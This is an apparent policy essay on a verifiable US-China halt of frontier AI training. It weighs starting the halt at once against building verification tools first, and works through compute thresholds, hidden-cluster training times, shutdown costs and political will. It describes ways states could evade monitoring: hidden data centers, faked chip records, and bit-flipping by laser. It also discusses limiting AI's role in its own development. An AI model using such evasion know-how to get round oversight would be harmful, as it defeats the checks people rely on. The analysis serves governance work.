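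The "Compute Pause Button" would be much harder to start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) combines limits built into hardware, tracking of chips and their buyers, and legal controls on exports and production. It compares these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. Taken literally, the comparison means a pause can't begin until the hardware limits work. Even licenses for current chips could take one to three years.

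Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the technology, institutions or political will exist. They want governments to start building now and regulators to be able to revise the compute threshold quickly as algorithms improve. Their plan lacks a policy for detecting hidden data centers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, although Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed the plan that is easiest to start. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes three steps:

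- AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for some of this because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

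The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order. The plan can start early because its first two steps don't require one rival state to check another. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, so the plan isn't a halt. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

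### How long a gap governments could tolerate

A halt that starts early leaves a gap between the day it takes effect and the day governments can properly check it. The danger depends on how much computing a cheater could do during that gap. The time needed to reach a compute threshold is

T = C / (N × s × u),

where C is the threshold in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's speed and u is the share of that speed the training run achieves.

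Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization, together they perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day. They would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 290 days. The table also shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally capable model later, if the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year.

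| Compute needed when the halt begins | Training time at the start | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2.9 days | 23 hours | 8 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 11 months |

If only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP were dangerous, governments could begin a halt several months before the verification tools were ready. A cheater with 10,000 hidden chips would finish only about 60% of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in six months. If models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP were dangerous, inspectors would have to find the chips within three days, which is unrealistic.

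Scher and colleagues set their draft treaty's compute threshold below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. A secret three-day run would therefore violate the treaty but might not produce a dangerous model.

That safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. At a threefold improvement each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years. A single discovery could use up most of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change beyond 30 days. Lower thresholds would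 also require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

The draft's deadlines leave room for violations. During the 120 days allowed for registering chips, about 240 hidden H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and about 24,000 could reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The limit on further training of existing models is even weaker, because owners could keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips could reach the 10<sup>23</sup> limit in 73 days.

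The largest known sites need attention first because they could perform the most computation in a short gap. Colossus 2 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two days. 100,000 H100s could perform 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the 10 days that the draft's staged alternative allows for declaring the largest sites. The largest sites are also the easiest to find and switch off. A crude halt could reduce the gap to days for most large data centers, but the gap for small hidden ones might last for years.

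### The case for starting at once

Supporters of an immediate start argue that governments can use access to labs in place of verification tools that don't exist yet. AI Frontiers argues that whole-lab inspection could by itself sustain a slowdown for many years, leaving ample time to develop better tools. It also suggests that the United States could begin by slowing its own companies and offering mutual inspections, which China would have a strong incentive to accept because uncontrolled AI built anywhere could harm it.

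Where access is not enough, governments can switch chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. If a monitoring device is late, the chips stay off and their owners bear the loss, just as they would if inspectors were late.

An early halt could also make verification easier. Suppose governments wait three years for better tools while the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given model threefold a year. The world's chips could then form about 420 times as many clusters capable of a given violation. If governments instead stopped chip production immediately and slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the number would rise only about 3.4-fold. The 1.5-fold figure is a guess, and some algorithm research needs few chips, so a halt on training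 alone might not slow progress that much. But even an imperfect halt would keep the number of such clusters much lower while engineers developed the tools.

Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so if governments wait, developers may pass that point without anyone noticing. If a developer has already trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments have to stop new training and also control everyone who runs the model, which would take more invasive checks.

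Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for starting with a ban on what governments can check. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. An AI halt could similarly begin with very large clusters and add smaller ones later. The comparison is imperfect because a fixed limit on compute, unlike a fixed limit on explosive yield, would allow more capable models as algorithms improve.

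### The case for preparing first

An early halt may collapse before the verification tools are ready. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. Harack and colleagues similarly say that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. If crude checks left serious doubts, a government might keep a secret team working in case its rival was cheating. The rival might then discover the team and conclude that the agreement was worthless.

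Crude verification also requires the largest concessions from governments when they have the least evidence that it works. A government might refuse to admit foreign inspectors or leave its chips idle, but accept sealed devices a few years later.

Even governments that accepted the crude version might abandon it, and the risk grows with the length of the wait. For illustration, if it had an 80% chance of surviving each year, it would have only about a 51% chance of surviving three years. With a 90% annual chance, that would rise to 73%. If a government prepares first, its public has to accept the crude stage for less time, or not at all.

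The halt could collapse quickly because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the breakout time short. Breakout time is how long a country would need to build superintelligence after abandoning the agreement. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and their supply chain. Their draft asks for 12 months' notice before withdrawal, but a government that wanted to race would have little reason to wait. They mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Those would be a much stronger deterrent, but someone would have to build and test them first, which is a reason to prepare before halting.

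Designing devices, testing them and tracking chips at the factory do not require a halt, so people who favor an immediate start and people who would wait for the tools can both support this work now. They still disagree about what governments should do if a crisis produces an agreement before the work is finished. Early preparation would make that choice easier, because waiting looks more reasonable when the missing tool is months away than when it is years away.

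### The skeptics' case

Some skeptics think governments would fail whether they began the halt first or built the tools first. Monitoring equipment in declared data centers, however good, cannot detect chips elsewhere, and nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days and 10<sup>27</sup> in about 290. Postponing the halt for three years to improve the equipment would not reveal such sites.

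To protect secrets, governments may refuse to open military sites to inspectors. The draft treaty offers automated monitoring instead, but that monitoring can't yet withstand tampering by a state. AI Frontiers, which disagrees with the skeptics, describes their concern that China could fake a chip's records by physically extracting its secret keys or using lasers to flip bits. On the first day of a halt, military sites would have to admit inspectors, switch off their chips or remain unchecked.

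Some politicians conclude that the United States shouldn't stop. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China.

Supporters can partly answer the objection about undeclared compute. Tracking new chips would keep hidden sites from growing, which is a good reason to start tracking early even if governments postpone the halt.

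A secret project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research they want to restrict. The two governments could interview them, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies would probably notice if several dozen leading researchers disappeared from public life. This check weakens as AI does more of the research, since a hidden project would need fewer people.

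How much the remaining risk matters depends on what a government fears. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 290 days to do what Colossus 2 could do in about 19 days in an open race. A government that mainly fears falling behind might therefore prefer a halt with some cheating, because the cheater would progress much more slowly than an open rival. But one that fears a dangerous model anywhere in the world could not accept such a halt, since one successful secret run might be enough. The skeptics are right that neither crude nor advanced tools can guarantee a complete halt, but their case is weaker against a halt that aims only to stop the largest training runs.

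### Tolerance for intrusive access

An immediate start depends most on whether governments will let foreign inspectors in. So far, the evidence of greater openness comes from within the United States. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. Their work could show whether outsiders with broad access notice violations, but it would not show that a Chinese inspector could get the same access.

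Diplomacy between the two countries has produced much less. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for President Trump and President Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei credits the White House with steps afterward to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. These steps are useful, but Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the preparations countries could make today, long before a halt.

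Chinese suspicion may be a serious obstacle. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run *Global Times* said that the American camps for and against slowing down both want to contain China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

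Americans have the opposite worry, that a halt would give up their lead. Both concerns make sense, because under the draft American companies could keep running the better models they already have but could not use their larger data centers to train even better ones. Negotiators would have to settle this dispute before inspections could begin.

Governments that refused whole-lab inspection might still accept inspectors who only count chips and watch power switches, but this would make the halt much more expensive.

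### The cost of switching chips off

Chip prices give a rough estimate of the commercial cost of a shutdown, which Koopmanschap and Barten did not study. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. At that price, the 50 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 would cost about $1.6 trillion. If chips last five years, switching them all off would waste about $310 billion of equipment a year, or $26 billion a month.

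Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, which makes the estimate too high. But the estimate leaves out idle buildings, canceled contracts and the lost value of AI services to their users. Those losses could easily be larger than the cost of the chips.

By comparison, designing a secure retrofit and building a small trusted data center would together cost at most about $87 million, on the earlier estimates. A worldwide shutdown would waste that much in idle equipment in about two and a half hours, so early preparation that shortened a shutdown by even one day would save many times its cost. This is the strongest economic argument for preparing now, and it applies even for people who expect to start with crude measures.

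Governments could reduce the cost by letting some chips serve existing models under bandwidth limits. Owners who had to move small clusters into monitored buildings could still use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Companies would probably resist the remaining losses. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, thinks competing incentives within the industry could make even a slowdown unlikely. A full shutdown would be a much larger sacrifice, and companies would lobby to end it while their chips were off. A shutdown looks realistic as an emergency measure lasting weeks or months, but much less realistic as a way to wait three years for verification devices.

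### How long political will lasts

The American public seems open to slowing AI. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in early October, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. At least half of every party, age group and gender chose "too fast". The question did not mention a shutdown or foreign inspectors, so the poll is better evidence of concern than of willingness to accept the downsides of a halt.

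Political leaders are less enthusiastic. Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI companies to be accountable for what they create but thinks it is important to stay ahead of China. Amodei has publicly called for slower progress but rejects a pause. Fewer people support plans that would stop frontier training than support the general idea of slowing down.

According to AI Frontiers, the will for a slowdown could appear rapidly if AI caused mass unemployment or spread weapons of mass destruction. josefely's scenario for an agreement also starts after a warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe. But there is little evidence about how long such support would last. People might lose interest after a few quiet months, especially if the halt had prevented further incidents and they missed the services it had shut down.

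Arms control agreements can last once they work. The INF Treaty survived until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it. But the two governments needed relatively little patience with an unfinished system, even though the scanner at Votkinsk was late. They also gave up weapons they could do without, whereas an AI halt would restrict a growing industry. The treaty is therefore encouraging evidence that a mature halt could last, but it is little help in predicting whether governments would tolerate a halt that was both costly and crude.

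Waiting is also risky, as the long delays to the Chip Security Act and the nuclear test ban suggest. If governments used a crisis only to start a research program, there might be no support left for a halt by the time the program finished.

If political support may not last, governments should begin with measures that would remain useful without it. They could record every new chip at the factory, count the chips in large data centers and move scattered clusters into fewer buildings. If the halt collapsed after a year, those records would still help a later agreement. Idling chips for a year would delay training temporarily but have much less lasting benefit.

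### Starting while AI speeds up AI research

The plans written in 2025 may already underestimate how much a halt has to restrict. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The IFP report interprets the July statement by AI company employees as a claim that their companies are close to fully automating AI research.

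Faster research would shorten the tolerable wait for verification tools. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to train a given model would fall ninefold a year. A training run that initially took 289 days on 10,000 H100s would take 32 days after one year and about four days after two. A three-year wait would be far too long unless the halt slowed algorithmic research as well as training.

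Letting existing models keep running would also be riskier. Scher and colleagues allowed this partly because models in August 2025 did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, an assumption that is harder to defend if AI systems now design their successors. A data center that trained nothing could still break the halt by running thousands of AI systems that do research. Bandwidth limits, which are aimed at training, would not stop this.

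Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would become harder the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement, and might eventually become impossible. A halt that began in late 2026 would need stricter checks than the one they designed in 2025. Inspectors would have to find out what AI agents were working on, or operators would have to switch off more chips. The growing difficulty of monitoring makes starting before the tools are ready more expensive and intrusive, as those who want to prepare first fear, but it also makes waiting more dangerous.

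The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued before the September summit that efforts to control AI need time most of all, and that the two governments could help create it. Limiting AI's role in AI research might be the quickest way to gain that time. Only a few companies do this work at the frontier, and whole-lab inspection could enforce the limits while ordinary customers kept their services. Amodei's proposed law also includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A country could impose these limits on its own companies before any foreign inspector arrived, though it would have to decide how long to keep them if its rival did not follow.
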